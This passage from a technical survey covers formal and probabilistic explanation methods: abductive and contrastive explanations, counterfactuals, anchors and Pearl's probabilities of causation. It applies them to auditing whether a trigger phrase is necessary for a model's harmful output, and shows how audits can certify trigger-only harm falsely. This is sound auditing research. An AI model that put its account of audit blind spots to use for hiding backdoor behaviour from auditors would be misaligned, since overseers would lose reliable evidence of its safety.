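For the proof, suppose we fix the features in a set A and let the others vary. The output can change only if the free features include a whole contrastive explanation. So A guarantees the output exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, and the minimal sets that do this are the abductive explanations. Conversely, changing the features in C can change the output exactly when the features outside C don't guarantee it. This means that no abductive explanation lies entirely outside C, so C hits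 all of them. On x′, for example, a set that hits both {q} and {t, s} must contain q and at least one of t and s, so the minimal ones are {t, q} and {s, q}.

Ignatiev and colleagues derived the result from Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosis. The input's feature values contradict the assumption that the model gives some other output. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of values that still produces the contradiction, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal resolves it. Computer scientists already had algorithms for listing both kinds of set, and these need only minor changes to list explanations.

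The result is also a good check on explanations found by eye. In an example from the same paper, a decision tree predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. It predicts that the user skips long items and reads short ones unless they are follow-ups by unknown authors. For a short item in a new thread by a known author, the paper gives {short, new thread} as the only abductive explanation. But the prediction changes if the item becomes long, or if the thread becomes a follow-up and the author becomes unknown, so the contrastive explanations are {length} and {thread, author}. The minimal sets that hit both are {length, thread} and {length, author}. The tree does predict "reads" for every short item by a known author, so {short, known author} is also an abductive explanation, which the paper omits.

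With the hitting-set result, a necessity claim can be tested on a single input, which can be any harmless input without the trigger. The trigger is necessary for harm exactly when its absence is enough to guarantee a harmless output, and so exactly when every contrastive explanation of that input contains t. The input y fails the test because {s} is one of its contrastive explanations, and adding s to y produces 0,1,1,0, the harmful input without the trigger.

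Contrastive explanations of harmful outputs are less informative. The explanation {t} of x shows that x without t is harmless, which is no evidence against the claim and very little for it. The explanation {t, s} of x′ refutes the claim, but only because it is minimal. If removing t alone had made x′ harmless, the explanation would have been {t}, so x′ without t must still be harmful.

The test works only if "the trigger is present" is itself a feature. In the earlier example of a 100-token prompt and the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the features are token positions. If the prompt shares no tokens with the phrase, it has 97 contrastive explanations, each a set of four consecutive positions. No position belongs to all 97, so the test fails even though the necessity claim is true of that model.

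### Necessary reasons

Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, call contrastive explanations "necessary reasons". They start from a formula called the complete reason for the output on a given input. Another input satisfies this formula exactly when the feature values it shares with the given input are enough to guarantee that output. The formula's prime implicants are the abductive explanations, and its prime implicates are the contrastive ones.

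The complete reason for the harm on x is t ∧ q. The input 0,1,1,0 is also harmful, but it shares only the presence of q and the absence of p with x, and these don't guarantee harm. It is harmful for a different reason, which the complete reason for x doesn't cover. So if t is a necessary reason for the harm on x, then without t the output would be either harmless or harmful for some other reason. A safety claim also has to rule out harm for other reasons.

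The complete reason for x′ is q ∧ (t ∨ s), which is also the formula for harm in the whole model, so its prime implicates are again q and t ∨ s. Harm therefore requires a request of the relevant type and at least one of two phrases, but neither phrase is necessary by itself. Someone who looks only for single features that harm requires will find only q.

One can get the necessary reasons for any harmful input by taking the prime implicates of harm, removing the values that the input lacks, and keeping the smallest sets that remain. The input x lacks s, so this shortens "t or s" to "t", and the explanation of x then looks like a stronger claim about the trigger than the model supports.

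When features have more than two values, a contrastive explanation guarantees only that some change to the features it names would change the output. In an example from Darwiche and Ji, a college rejects an applicant who has a medium grade average and failed both the essay and the interview. One necessary reason consists of the grade average and the essay. If the applicant had passed the essay, the college would have admitted them with a high average but still rejected them with a low one. A position in a prompt can hold tens of thousands of different tokens, so learning that some replacement would change the output may not help much.

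Listing these explanations is practical for some small models. Darwiche and Ji prove that in a decision tree, an input has at most as many contrastive explanations as the tree has leaves with a different output. A harmless input therefore has at most as many as there are harmful leaves. An auditor of a small decision-tree filter could list them all and check whether each contains the trigger.

### Features that are necessary for one output

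Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, call a feature relevant to an output if it appears in at least one abductive explanation of that output, and irrelevant otherwise. Like Darwiche and Hirth, they call it necessary if it appears in all of them. On x, both t and q are necessary. On x′, q is necessary, and t and s are relevant but not necessary. The feature p is irrelevant on both.

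Under this definition, a feature t is necessary for an output exactly when changing t alone can change the output, so necessity can be tested without listing every explanation. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025) prove this in a few lines in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*. If changing t alone can't change the output, the other features together guarantee it, so some abductive explanation omits t. If changing t alone can change the output, even all the other features together don't guarantee it, so every abductive explanation must include t.

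The check therefore takes little compute, even for a large neural network. It needs one run of the model for each alternative value of the feature, so only one extra run if the feature is the presence or absence of a phrase. For one token position with a vocabulary of 49,152, it could take 49,151 runs. Determining relevance is much harder, and Huang and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even for monotonic classifiers, in which raising the value of a feature never lowers the class.

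Their examples include a model that outputs 1 when at least two of three features are present. If all three are present, no single feature is necessary, because the other two are enough. An investigator who removes one feature at a time would see no change in the output and might wrongly conclude that none of the features matters.

If the output stays harmful without the trigger, as on x′, the necessity claim is false. If the output becomes harmless, as on x, the result applies only to that input. Proving the claim requires a search that covers the whole domain.

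The check is still worth running. Suppose a team draws 200 inputs at random with the testing frequencies, so t and q each appear in half of the inputs and s in 1%. Whenever an input with t produces harm, the team also runs a copy without t, which adds about 50 runs. Any input that contains q and s now exposes the exception, whether or not it contains t, so the chance of missing the exception falls from 61% to 37%. With 1,000 inputs, it falls from 8% to 0.7%.

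### What "globally necessary" means

Bassan and colleagues call a feature globally necessary only if it is necessary at every input. The trigger is therefore not globally necessary by their definition, even in a model where harm occurs exactly when q AND t is true.

A trigger t is globally necessary if changing it always changes the output. Each input that contains t has a counterpart that differs only in lacking t, so exactly one input in each pair is harmful, and exactly half of all possible inputs are harmful. If t is also necessary for harm in the ordinary sense, meaning that every harmful input contains t, then the harmful input in each pair is the one with t. The model is therefore harmful when t is present and harmless when it is absent, whatever else the input contains.

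Capdevielle and Cifuentes propose a weaker global notion. They call a feature useful if there is at least one input at which changing it alone changes the output, and they score features by the number of such inputs. If harm is possible and requires the trigger, the trigger must be useful, but a useful trigger need not be required. Four models with the same four features show how these ideas come apart:

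| Harm occurs when | Inputs at which changing t changes the output | Is t globally necessary? | Does every harmful input contain t? |
|---|---|---|---|
| q AND t | 8 of 16 | no | yes |
| q AND (t OR s) | 4 of 16 | no | no |
| exactly one of t and s is present | 16 of 16 | yes | no |
| t is present | 16 of 16 | yes | yes |

The trigger is useful in all four. The score doesn't show whether the necessity claim is true either, since the claim is true of a model that scores 8 and false of one that scores 16.

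The published term is misleading, and the property it names is hard to verify. Bassan and colleagues show that checking whether a feature of a neural network is globally necessary is co-NP-complete, whereas the check for one input takes polynomial time. An auditor who completed the global check would learn whether the trigger matters for every input, but would still have to check whether harm can occur without it.

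### Finding the nearest change

Counterfactual explanations became popular in machine learning after *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed them for people affected by automated decisions. Someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 might learn that £45,000 would have been enough. This explanation doesn't require the applicant to understand the model or the lender to reveal how it works.

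To find a counterfactual for an input v, a program searches for an altered input z that minimizes

*λ(f(z) − c)² + d(v, z)*

where f(z) is the model's numerical output, c is the desired output, and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalizes z for missing the desired output, and the second penalizes it for straying from v. The program solves the problem repeatedly with larger and larger values of λ until the output is close enough to c.

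A counterfactual explanation depends heavily on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then asked what would have to be different for each student to get an average prediction. One student with a strong prediction had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With ordinary squared distance, the counterfactual had a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible, and nearly the same exam score. When they scaled each feature by how much it varies among students, the counterfactual had a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1. They recommend a distance that adds up the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's typical spread, because it tends to change only a few features.

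An output can also have several good counterfactual explanations, and Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people a varied selection. In the four-feature model, x has two equally near counterfactuals, one without t and one without q. For x′, the only nearest counterfactual is the one without q, because removing both t and s would take two changes. A program that returns only the nearest counterfactual would therefore leave out t and s on x′, although the harm depends on at least one of them being present.

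A counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that race may still have mattered when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. In their experiments, the counterfactuals for Black students changed the students' race and those for white students didn't, even though the same network had graded both groups.

Some counterfactuals are not meaningful to people. Researchers had long known how to make an image classifier give the wrong answer by altering an image very slightly. Wachter and colleagues point out that these alterations, called adversarial perturbations, are also counterfactuals. They typically change many pixels by amounts people can barely see. The altered image also seems to lie just outside the range of real images, so it is close to the original but not a realistic alternative to it.

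A string of gibberish makes a poor explanation, but it can still be a valid counterexample. If the string lacks the trigger, produces the harmful behavior, and is in the claim's domain, then the claim that the trigger is necessary is false. Whether such strings belong in the domain depends on what the claim is for. A developer worried about attackers has to include them, because attackers can type anything. A developer interested only in ordinary users may leave them out, but then has to define an ordinary prompt precisely enough for others to tell what the claim covers.

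An auditor can use the same kind of search to try to refute a necessity claim. The search starts from a harmless input without the trigger and looks for a harmful one, excluding the trigger throughout. Finding one refutes the claim, but the claim may still be false if the search fails, because the search can settle on the best answer nearby and miss a better one elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues start each search from several random points, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

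### Scores for necessity and sufficiency

Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use counterfactuals to score how necessary and how sufficient a feature value is. To measure necessity, they have a program search for a certain number of counterfactuals per input, changing only that feature, and record the fraction it finds. To measure sufficiency, they hold the feature fixed, let everything else change, and measure how far the fraction found falls below the fraction found when all features can change. If the feature value is enough to produce the output, the program should find no counterfactuals while that value stays fixed.

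They applied these scores to LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that rank features by importance, using 200 test inputs from each of three income and credit datasets. On German-Credit, which has 20 features, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity score above 50%, and the scores were often below 30%. When the program could change only the features outside the top three, it succeeded almost every time. The top features' sufficiency scores were close to zero on both German-Credit and Adult-Income. So ranking first in importance is, by itself, weak evidence that a trigger phrase is necessary or sufficient for the behavior.

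The necessity score would be a poor substitute for the necessity claim. Like Pearl's probability of necessity, it is calculated only from cases in which the feature and the outcome are both present. In the four-feature model, removing t from a harmful input that contains it prevents the harm whenever s is absent. If we request one counterfactual per input, the trigger's score is 99% in testing and 50% in deployment. But only 2% of harmful inputs in deployment contain the trigger, and the score ignores the other 98%, so a score of 50% does not mean that the trigger accounts for about half of the harm.

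The score also depends on the number of counterfactuals requested. A trigger that is either present or absent has only one alternative value. If researchers ask for four different counterfactuals and allow only the trigger to change, the program can find at most one, so the score can't exceed 25% even if removing the trigger works every time.

### Five types of counterfactual

The word "counterfactual" covers explanations with very different guarantees. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) sorts them using nine axioms. It defines an explainer as a function that takes a model and an input and returns sets of feature values. Let E be any set the explainer returns.

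| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Success | Every input gets at least one explanation |
| Non-Triviality | E is never empty |
| Equivalence | Inputs with the same output get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | E contains only values that the input has |
| Coreness | E contains only values shared by every input with that output |
| Sceptical Validity | Changing everything in E, and nothing else, always changes the output |
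| Novelty | E contains only values that the input doesn't have |
| Strong Validity | Every input that contains E gets a different output |
| Weak Validity | Putting E into the input changes its output |

Amgoud and Cooper prove that different combinations of these axioms pick out five types of explanation. "Necessary reasons" are values whose absence would change the output, and "sufficient reasons" are values whose presence would change it. The examples below all concern harm in the four-feature model.

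| Type | Defining axioms | Example | Can it state that harm needs t? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Coreness, Non-Triviality | {q present} | yes, as {t present} |
| Sceptical necessary reason | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | {t present}, for x | no |
| Global sufficient reason | Strong Validity | {t absent, s absent} | yes, as {t absent} |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | Novelty, Strong Validity | {q absent}, for x | yes, as {t absent} |
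| Credulous sufficient reason | Novelty, Weak Validity | {t absent}, for x | no |

If {t present} is a global necessary reason for harm, every input without t is harmless, which is exactly the necessity claim. But this type of reason can't express a wider trigger, where harm needs at least one of the phrases t and s, because listing them together would mean that harm needs both.

Global sufficient reasons are more flexible. If {t absent} is one, it expresses the contrapositive of the necessity claim, and {t absent, s absent} correctly expresses that harm needs t or s. With two classes, the minimal global sufficient reasons are the prime implicants of harmlessness, so they give the same guarantee as an abductive explanation of a harmless output. Sceptical sufficient reasons also give that guarantee, but they can mention only values that the input lacks. {t absent, s absent} qualifies for x′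 but not for x, because s is already absent from x. An auditor who started from x therefore couldn't state the wider claim in this form.

The claim "without the trigger, the output would have been harmless" can have a strong or a weak meaning. For x, {t absent} is a credulous sufficient reason, which means only that removing t from this input changes the output. If {t absent} were a global sufficient reason, no input without t would produce a harmful output. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing counterfactual explainers, including those that search for the nearest change, return credulous sufficient reasons. Readers should assume the weak meaning unless a paper or an audit proves something more.

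They also prove that no explainer can satisfy the axioms Success, Non-Triviality and Coreness together, because the inputs that get a certain output may have no feature value in common. The harmless inputs of the four-feature model, for example, share none. A tool that reports global necessary reasons must therefore be able to return nothing, and a tool that always names something the behavior supposedly needs is reporting something weaker. Global sufficient reasons always exist, but sometimes only in a trivial form, as a complete description of an input with a different output.

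The types also differ in how hard they are to check. For a classifier that can be written as a Boolean formula over yes-or-no features, checking a proposed credulous sufficient reason or sceptical necessary reason takes time proportional to the number of features, but neither type can support the necessity claim. Checking any of the three types that can state the claim is co-NP-complete.

### When the inputs or the model change

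A counterfactual describes the model's output on two inputs, so it remains true however often those inputs occur. In deployment, the pair x and y still shows that the harm on x depended on t, but it provides no information about any other input, including the ones with s that become common there. The scores that Mothilal and Tan propose depend on frequencies, which is why the trigger's necessity score falls from 99% to 50% without any change to the model.

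An update to the model can overturn a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues present theirs as advice based on the current model, and the search for the nearest change makes that advice fragile, because it favors altered inputs that are only just past the point where the output changes. Mothilal and Tan use a toy model that outputs 1 when

*0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ ≥ 0.5.*

If both features equal 1, reducing x₁ by 0.12 lowers the total to 0.496, and the output changes to 0. If retraining raises the first weight from 0.45 to 0.46, the total for the same altered input is 0.505, and the counterfactual no longer changes the output.

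Deleting a trigger is a larger change than this, but a model update can still stop the deletion from preventing harm. In the earlier example, a model is harmful when q AND t is true, and an update makes it respond to s as well. Before the update, removing t makes each of the four harmful inputs harmless. After the update, removing t still works on the two inputs without s but fails on the two with s, so half of the counterfactuals are false.

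Rechecking a stored counterfactual takes only two runs of the model, so a team can easily repeat all of them after every update. But these checks miss the problem if none of the stored inputs contains s. If the team drew 100 harmful inputs at the testing frequencies, there is a 37% chance of this, and all 100 counterfactuals would still hold after the update even though s can now cause harm without t. Amgoud and Cooper leave the robustness of their newly identified types to future research.

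## Anchors and other probabilistic rules

An anchor is an if-then rule under which a model almost always gives the same output. It resembles an abductive explanation that allows a few exceptions, so a program can find an anchor by running the model on many altered inputs, without a solver or access to the model's internals. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed the method, and the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers still widely use it as a baseline. An anchor for a harmless output can amount to the claim that harm doesn't occur without the trigger, but that claim holds only for the mix of inputs the program sampled.

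### Precision, coverage and the search

Let v be the input whose output we want to explain. A rule A is a set of conditions that v meets, such as "t is absent". The method draws altered inputs z from a perturbation distribution, which someone has to choose, and scores each rule by two quantities:

*precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(v), given that z satisfies A)*

*coverage(A) = P(z satisfies A)*

A rule is an anchor if its precision meets a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. In one of their examples, a model classifies "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor consists of the words "not" and "bad". Similar sentences that contain both words nearly always get the same classification.

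The search starts from the empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition at a time. At each step it looks for the longer rule with the highest precision, using as few runs of the model as possible. It treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, where each pull draws one altered input that satisfies a rule and checks whether the output stays the same. An algorithm called KL-LUCB keeps a confidence interval for each rule's precision and draws more samples for the rules it can't yet tell apart. The full version keeps the ten best rules at every step, so that one poor early choice doesn't decide the result.

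When a rule appears precise enough, the program keeps sampling until the samples show with high confidence whether its precision is above or below the threshold. Among the rules that pass, the program returns the one with the highest coverage. A rule that lists every feature of v always passes, so the search always returns a rule, though it may apply to almost nothing besides v.

Anchors remain precise on new data of the same kind. Ribeiro and colleagues tested them on three tabular datasets with three types of model. Average precision on held-out data was between 93.4% and 99.7%, and the average anchor covered between 1.1% and 28.6% of the held-out inputs.

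### "No trigger, no harm"

For tabular data, the sampler fixes the features named in the rule and copies the rest from a randomly chosen row of a validation dataset. Every precision the program measures therefore depends on the frequencies in that dataset.

In the four-feature model, harm occurs when q AND (t OR s) is true, so the input y, which contains only q, is harmless. These are the scores of some candidate rules for y, with the frequencies used earlier for testing and deployment:

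| Rule | Precision, testing | Coverage, testing | Precision, deployment | Coverage, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 74.75% | 100% | 74.75% | 100% |
| t absent | 99.5% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
| s absent | 75% | 99% | 99.5% | 50% |
| q present | 49.5% | 50% | 49.5% | 50% |
| t absent, s absent | 100% | 49.5% | 100% | 49.5% |

With testing data, the search returns "t absent". An exception requires both q and s, so the precision is 1 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.995, well above the threshold. A developer could reasonably read this as "no trigger, no harm". In deployment, the same rule has a precision of 0.75, and a search on deployment data would return "s absent" instead, even though the model is the same.

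Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the confidence test only guards against bad luck in sampling. More samples would strengthen the evidence that the rule's precision, 0.995, is above the 0.95 threshold. A simple test at 95% confidence would accept the rule after 59 samples without an exception, and there is a 74% chance that 59 samples contain none.

For a harmless output, the precision of "t absent" is the share of untriggered inputs that are harmless. This anchor is therefore a weaker version of the necessity claim, in which up to 5% of the inputs without the trigger may be harmful. But if the trigger occurs in 1% of inputs and 5% of the others are harmful, at least 83% of all harmful inputs lack the trigger.

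The threshold is even easier to meet when relevant requests are rare. If they made up 1% of deployment traffic instead of half, the precision of "t absent" would rise to 99.5%, although half of the relevant requests without the trigger would still produce harm. The rule with no conditions would also have a precision of about 99.5%, and since no rule can have higher coverage, it would be the best anchor for every harmless output.

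A stricter threshold can fix the example. At 0.999, the search on testing data rejects "t absent" and returns "t absent, s absent", which is correct for all sixteen inputs. But confirming precision that high takes many more samples, and the rules tend to become narrower. *ReasonX* (2026) reports that raising the required confidence made anchors longer and reduced their coverage.

The threshold can also hide a change to the model. Suppose harm originally required both q and t, so the rule "t absent" had a precision of 100%. After an update makes the model respond to s as well, the rule's precision in testing falls to 99.5%. The rule meets the threshold both times, so a team that repeats the search after the update gets the same reassuring answer.

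Like an abductive explanation, an anchor for a harmful output gives only a sufficient condition for that output. For x, the search returns "t present, q present" with either set of frequencies. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes the method's output as a statement of probabilistic sufficiency.

### What the sampler does to text

In the 2018 paper, the sampler for text replaces words with similar ones of the same part of speech. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, found that the official software's default setting instead replaces each word outside the rule, with probability 1/2, with the placeholder "UNK". Users can choose to have a language model fill the gaps, but Lopardo and colleagues expect most to keep the default.

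The default sampler can therefore delete a phrase but never add one. If harm requires at least one of t and s, and a harmless prompt contains neither, then none of its altered copies contains either phrase, so all of them are harmless and every rule has a precision of 100%. The search has not tested what happens when a phrase is added. A text anchor also can't include the absence of a trigger, since it lists only words that the prompt contains. Lopardo and colleagues mention a proposed extension that also uses absent words. The sampler in the 2018 paper does insert new words, but it would almost never produce a rare phrase such as "Quartz ledger:".

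With a harmful prompt, the sampler can delete the trigger, so the anchor will usually include it. An exception can arise when a word is repeated. Lopardo and colleagues consider a model that labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". If "very" appears m times, the sampler deletes every occurrence with probability 2⁻ᵐ. For four occurrences this is 6.25%, so the anchor has to include "very" to reach a precision of 95%. For five it is 3.1%, so "good" alone is enough to reach 95% and the anchor omits "very". They ran the real software 100 times on each version and saw this happen in most runs.

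An anchor could omit a trigger that appears five times in a prompt, even if the model never misbehaves without that trigger. In an exact abductive explanation, the omission would count against the claim that the trigger is necessary, but in an anchor it may only mean that the sampler rarely removed every copy.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

A user wouldn't write a prompt with half its words replaced by "UNK", and the model probably never saw anything like it in training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that people misinterpret results from such inputs. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs far from that data, the output depends heavily on the random starting weights and on settings the developers chose for other reasons.

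The clearest example is a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To measure how much a word matters, the explanation method replaces it with a MASK token and records the change in the output. But the model never received MASK by itself during this training, so it never learned what to output for it.

Hase and colleagues measured the effect by deleting random words from inputs in five ways and recording how much accuracy fell. Accuracy with one method was often more than 10 percentage points lower than with the best one. They then trained new models on both the ordinary inputs and copies with most of the words removed. These models were up to 22.9 points more accurate on inputs with missing words and lost 0.7 points on ordinary inputs, averaged over six datasets.

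Another test measured how much confidence a model loses in its original answer when only the words chosen by the anchor search remain. On SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the average loss was 11.9 points for the ordinary models and 31.0 for the specially trained ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the loss was smaller with special training, at 6.1 points compared with 12.0. An anchor's apparent quality therefore depends partly on whether the model has learned to handle damaged text. The special training may make the measurements more meaningful, but it produces a new model, so the results apply to the model in use only if the developer replaces the original with the new one.

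For a safety claim, damaged inputs are likely to make the model look safer than it is. Suppose an auditor changes the sampler to insert the second phrase into half of the copies of y, and the request is recognizable only if ten particular words survive. Each word survives with probability 1/2, so only one copy in 1,024 still makes the request. Any rule that fixes none of those words will have a precision above 99.9%, even though inserting the phrase into the intact prompt would cause harm every time.

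Images raise the same difficulty. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) described an earlier version of the method that keeps some regions of a picture and covers the rest with another picture. They conceded that the results look nothing like real images, but considered this a better test than using gray patches. The 2018 paper lists the need for realistic perturbations among the method's limitations.

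### Checking anchors with a solver

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, tested whether anchors hold over the whole input space. They trained boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, on five datasets and computed an anchor for every distinct row. For each anchor, they used a solver to search for an input that satisfied the rule but got a different output. If there was one, they used the solver to repair the rule.

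| Dataset | Anchors with a counterexample | Average conditions in anchor | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German (credit) | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The running example is a small model that sorts animals into classes. It correctly classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor for that prediction is "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad also meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The corrected explanation has six conditions, including a tail and no legs.

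These results are compatible with the high precision that Ribeiro and colleagues measured. For boosted trees on the recidivism data, they reported an average precision of 94.8% on held-out rows, while the solver refuted 99.4% of the anchors for a similar model. An anchor may fail on one input in twenty and still meet its definition, but a single counterexample anywhere makes it fail the solver's test. The rule "t absent" would fail this test for y, because the input 0,1,1,0 is harmful. The audit therefore shows that anchors are poor evidence for a strict claim, which is the kind a developer needs when an attacker can choose the input. It doesn't show that anchors are usually wrong about typical inputs.

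One reply is that many of the counterexamples could never occur, such as a husband who isn't married. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* tested how much this matters. Its method searches a dataset for rules without exceptions, such as "every husband is married", and forbids the solver to break them. Across 62 versions of 24 public datasets, the share of anchors without a counterexample rose sharply:

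| Model | Any combination allowed | Mined rules enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Decision lists | 24.0% | 73.9% |
| Boosted trees | 13.9% | 73.0% |
| Binarized neural networks | 6.6% | 70.1% |

Much of the failure rate came from combinations that never appear in the data, but more than a quarter of the anchors still failed.

The corrected figures depend on the mined rules, which were on average over 99% accurate on held-out data but could still be wrong about inputs nobody has collected. If the rules come from 200 inputs drawn with the testing frequencies, there is a 37% chance that none of those inputs contains s without t. The rule "s appears only with t" would then fit the data perfectly, and the solver would exclude 0,1,1,0 as impossible, although any user could type it.

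### Exact probabilities and fixed samples

Other researchers have kept the idea of a rule with exceptions but replaced the sampling with an exact calculation. A set of features S is a δ-relevant set for v if

*P(f(z) = f(v), given that z agrees with v on S) ≥ δ.*

A probabilistic abductive explanation is a minimal set of this kind. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) notes that others call this probability precision. If δ = 1, the result is an ordinary abductive explanation. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reports that computing these explanations is hard for NP^PP, a class of problems that combine search with counting. Here the search is over sets of features, and checking each set requires counting the inputs on which the output changes. According to the paper, exact computation is unlikely to be practical in general.

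The calculation removes sampling error but still needs a distribution, usually one that weights all combinations of feature values equally. For y, the probability for "t absent" is then its completion count, 75%. "t absent" therefore fails at δ = 0.95, and the explanation is "t absent, s absent". Equal weights expose the second phrase here because they make it common, but in text they would hide such a phrase, because almost no random string of tokens contains a given four-token phrase. If harm required one, the empty set would pass at any realistic δ.

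Another approach makes exact rather than probabilistic statements about a fixed set of inputs. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez (2025), in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, replace "for all x in D" in the definition of an abductive explanation with "for all x in the sample". The sample can come from existing data or from running the model. With m features and n inputs, their algorithm finds one explanation in time proportional to mn, compared with m²n for an earlier algorithm. They tested it on 30 datasets with up to 250 features and more than a million rows. Once the contrastive explanations were available, finding an abductive one took at most 71 seconds, but listing all the contrastive ones took almost nine hours on the slowest dataset.

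Marques-Silva and colleagues call these abductive explanations optimistic, because a larger sample can show that they are missing features. In their example with four yes-or-no features, the first feature is enough to explain an output when the sample contains seven of the sixteen possible inputs. When the sample contains all sixteen, the explanation also needs the second feature.

The methods thus refer to different sets of inputs, and they disagree about whether "t absent" explains the harmless output on y:

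| Explanation | Exceptions allowed | Inputs the guarantee refers to | Is "t absent" enough for y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor, threshold 0.95 | up to 5%, with a small chance of error | the perturbation distribution | yes in testing, no in deployment |
| Probabilistic abductive, δ = 0.95 | up to 5% | all combinations, usually with equal weight | no |
| Sample-based abductive | none | the inputs in the sample | only if no sampled input is harmful without t |
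| Exact abductive | none | every input in the domain | no |

The testing data can mislead both the sample-based method and the anchor search. The sample-based method improves as the sample grows, because a single harmful input without t rules out "t absent", but an anchor search with a threshold of 0.95 would accept "t absent" no matter how many test inputs it drew.

Sample-based contrastive explanations hold up better as the sample grows. Each one comes from an input in the sample that gets a different output. A larger sample can shorten the list of features to change, but the original change still works. If the sample contains 0,1,1,0, the contrastive explanation of y is that adding s alone causes harm. This refutes the claim that harm needs t, and no later data can reverse that as long as the model stays the same.

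## Probabilities of causation and other causal measures of necessity

Auditors sometimes want a number for how necessary a trigger is, rather than a rule or an altered prompt. Research on causation offers several such numbers, two of which are called "probability of necessity". For the trigger t in the four-feature model, both are about 0.99 in testing, but in deployment one is 0.50 and the other is 0.02.

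### Pearl's three probabilities

The standard definitions come from a 1999 paper by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, *Probabilities of causation*. They compare what happened with what would have happened if one factor had been different. For a trigger t and a harmful output, they are:

*PN = P(harmless if t were removed, given that t is present and the output is harmful)*

*PS = P(harmful if t were added, given that t is absent and the output is harmless)*

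*PNS = P(harmful with t and harmless without it)*

PN is the probability of necessity, PS the probability of sufficiency, and PNS the probability of both together. PNS covers all inputs, and it combines the other two:

*PNS = P(t present, harmful) × PN + P(t absent, harmless) × PS*

In the four-feature model, harm occurs when q AND (t OR s) is true. Removing t therefore prevents the harm only when s is absent, so t has a PN of 0.99 in testing and 0.50 in deployment. Mothilal and Tan's method, with one counterfactual per input, gives t the same necessity scores.

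Pearl notes that PN gets the most attention in court, where the exposure and the injury are usually not in dispute and the plaintiff has to show that the injury would not have happened without the exposure. But a factor can have a high PN and still be a poor explanation. A fire would not have broken out without oxygen, so oxygen has a high PN, though few people would call it the explanation. In the four-feature model, q resembles the oxygen, with a PN of 1 in both testing and deployment, because no harm occurs without a request of the relevant type.

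### Why frequencies do not determine PN

Suppose someone bets on heads in a fair coin toss and wins a dollar without seeing the coin. If the bookmaker pays whenever the bet matches the coin, the coin must have landed heads and a bet on tails would have lost, so PN is 1. If the bookmaker ignores the bet and pays whenever the coin lands heads, the bettor would have won anyway, so PN is 0. Because bettors win half the time under either policy, whatever they bet, Pearl concludes that PN cannot be determined from any record of bets and wins, even from an experiment that assigns the bets at random.

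Observational data also suffer from confounding, where something else affects both the factor and the outcome. For example, people who type t may be more likely to make harmful requests.

Data can still narrow the range. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first presented in 2000, combine observed frequencies with the results of an experiment. Let P(harm | do(no t)) be the rate of harm when an experimenter removes t from every input that has it. Then

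*PN ≥ [P(harm) − P(harm | do(no t))] / P(t, harm)*

*PN ≤ [P(harmless | do(no t)) − P(no t, harmless)] / P(t, harm)*

with 0 and 1 as the outer limits. These bounds are sharp, which means that nobody can tighten them without further assumptions. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives similar formulas for causes and outcomes with many possible values, such as the token at a given position.

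PN equals the lower bound if adding t never prevents harm, a condition called monotonicity. Removing t everywhere has no effect on inputs that never had it, so any fall in the rate of harm comes from inputs that did. Under monotonicity, removing t can turn harmful inputs into harmless ones but not the reverse. The fall is then the share of all inputs that t made harmful, and dividing it by the share that are harmful and contain t gives PN. Without monotonicity, removing t may also make some inputs harmful, and if it does, the net fall understates how many became harmless. A team can detect some violations of monotonicity by checking whether the rate of harm rises after the removal, which happens only if t was preventing harm in some inputs.

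The formula is simpler if t is also exogenous, meaning that it occurs independently of everything else that affects the outcome:

*PN = 1 − P(harm | no t) / P(harm | t)*

Both conditions hold in the four-feature model. The formula gives a PN of 1 − 0.005/0.5 = 0.99 in testing and 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.50 in deployment. If an analyst couldn't assume monotonicity, these values would only be lower bounds on PN.

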